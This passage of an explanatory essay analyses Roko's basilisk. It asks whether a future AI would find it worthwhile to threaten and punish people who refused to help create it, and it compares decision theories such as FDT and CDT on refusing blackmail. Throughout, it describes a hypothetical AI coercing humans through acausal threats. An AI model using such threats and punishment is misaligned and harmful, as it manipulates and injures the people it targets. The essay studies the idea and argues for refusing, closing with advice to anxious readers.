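The test has so far treated the AI's behaviour as fixed, but a threat is worth making only if it changes what somebody does. An AI gains nothing by threatening someone it predicts will refuse, and it would lose the resources it used to punish them. People who would reliably refuse therefore face fewer threats.

One answer in the question thread denied that there is an objective fact about whether acausal extortion works. On this view, whether it works is a choice, because people who act on thoughts of extortion create the incentive for it. A commenter under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* similarly thought the simplest reply was to ignore acausal blackmail for the same reason one ignores ordinary blackmail, which is that no rational agent will attempt it if it doesn't work.

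Giving in to one AI's threat has the opposite effect, because it makes a person a better target for all the others. Another commenter in the thread compared it to paying Danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders, who then had reason to come back.

Yudkowsky claimed in a comment, quoted in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, that under decision theories like his own, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats", including threats to punish people for ignoring threats. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, several decision procedures can follow through on acausal threats and promises, but that doesn't imply that anyone can blackmail an agent that uses them.

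Blackmail is harder to define than it looks. A council that fines people for dumping rubbish is also threatening them, yet nobody thinks that rational people ignore fines. In an older LessWrong discussion, one participant tried to define blackmail as a threat that leaves its recipient worse off than the status quo. Another suspected that people wanted a definition that always made resisting rational, and doubted that one existed. "Ignore blackmail" is therefore best read as a rule of thumb for cases where a policy of refusing would have prevented the threat.

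FDT does not recommend refusal as a general rule. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a homeowner who hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her asking for $1,000 only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or it is true and she will not. If she gets the letter and pays, she can be certain that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying.

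But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If one house in ten has them, homeowners who would pay and homeowners who would refuse both lose an average of $100,000 to termites, and those who would pay lose another $900 on average to the predictor. Under both CDT and FDT, she should refuse. Someone could make the same mistake with the AI by helping because helpers seem to escape punishment, even if helping has no effect on what the AI does.

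### A threat that has already arrived

Schwarz thinks FDT's recommendation on blackmail is plainly wrong. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting how people will respond. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and paying $1 would still save you from ruin.

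How strange the advice seems depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who will pay. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and she approaches only people she expects to pay. Someone who would pay loses about $1. Someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 if she misjudges them, so refusing is the better policy only if she misjudges fewer than about one refuser in a million. If she misjudges one in 10,000, refusing loses $100 on average, and FDT should recommend paying too. FDT's advice therefore differs from Schwarz's only when the blackmailer is almost perfect, and in that case she blackmails hardly anyone who would refuse.

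A commenter under Schwarz's post argued that an infallible blackmailer would never approach someone who followed FDT, so the situation in which FDT does badly is impossible. Schwarz replied that he had meant a fallible blackmailer, which makes the situation rare but possible. LessWrong user dxu defended FDT differently, arguing that the person who seems to be facing the blackmailer might be only the hypothetical person in her prediction, and that refusing makes it likely that no real person ever faces her. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he decides could make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant but found no argument that it should affect what is rational.

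Schwarz also objected that FDT judges refusing mainly by situations in which no blackmailer has turned up and the agent has nothing to refuse. Defenders of FDT would accept this description and say that the whole point of the policy is to bring those situations about. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) supports evaluating policies, arguing that someone writing an agent's decision algorithm should not have it follow CDT if others will know how the agent makes decisions, because they can use that knowledge to exploit it.

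The target of an acausal threat is in a better position than the person in Schwarz's case, since nobody has sent them a demand. The AI doesn't exist yet and hasn't decided anything, so the target can still influence what it later learns about them. Even someone who follows CDT might want to leave the AI a record of firm refusal, for the same reason that a shop puts up a sign saying staff cannot open the safe.

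### Whether the AI would leave refusers alone

A policy of refusing protects people only if the AI makes exceptions for those it expects to refuse. The AI might instead punish everyone who refuses, including people no threat could have persuaded. This would use up resources, but making exceptions would encourage more people to adopt a policy of refusing. Similarly, if kidnappers released every hostage whose government never paid ransoms, more governments would stop paying.

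If so, one person's refusal may not protect them. Suppose 9,999 of the 10,000 people in the earlier example would give in. The AI's policy would still be worthwhile, and the person who refused might suffer for it. For this reason, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* compares people's situation to a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be safer if they all refused, but each may be afraid to refuse alone.

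However, a target who will refuse whatever the AI does is using the same strategy as an AI that will punish whatever the target does. Each wants the other to treat its policy as settled and adapt to it. The asker worried that the AI might have "got to me first in logical time", meaning that its policy comes first in the order of reasoning even though the AI comes later. But the target could claim the same priority. There is no accepted theory of which one should adapt, so the AI's threat doesn't automatically take precedence over the target's refusal.

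### A person who might give in

A commenter recommended choosing not to act on thoughts of extortion, but the asker questioned whether a person always has that option. The later post suggests that it may be too late to refuse once someone has thought about the threat in depth. People don't follow any decision theory consistently, and some pay ordinary blackmailers while others resist them.

This matters because a small chance of giving in could be enough to attract a threat. In the earlier example, one person's help was worth 10^−10 to the AI, and punishing that person would lose it 10^−16. Threatening them is worthwhile if the threat has more than about a one in a million chance of making them help. Hardly anyone could be sure that their chance of giving in was lower than that. But if punishing them lost the AI a million times more, the chance would have to be above 50%, and someone fairly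 determined to refuse would be a poor target.

So imperfect refusal may not remove the AI's incentive. That doesn't mean a person should give in, because they would still have to compare *d* × *H* with what they would lose by complying. The AI's ability to bluff also keeps *d* small, whether or not the person has any willpower.

Refusing also takes less willpower than the asker's worry suggests. Helping to build an AI would probably take years of work or a great deal of money, whereas a person can refuse by carrying on as before. The AI gains nothing from a person who is afraid but doesn't help it. Limited reasoning ability may even help a person refuse. A participant in another discussion observed that someone who can't or won't follow the argument to its conclusion is in effect committed to never giving in.

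In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reports that explanations never seem to satisfy people who are anxious about these threats, because they keep thinking of cases the last answer didn't cover. Raemon suggests finding something else to think about, and seeing a therapist if the worry persists.
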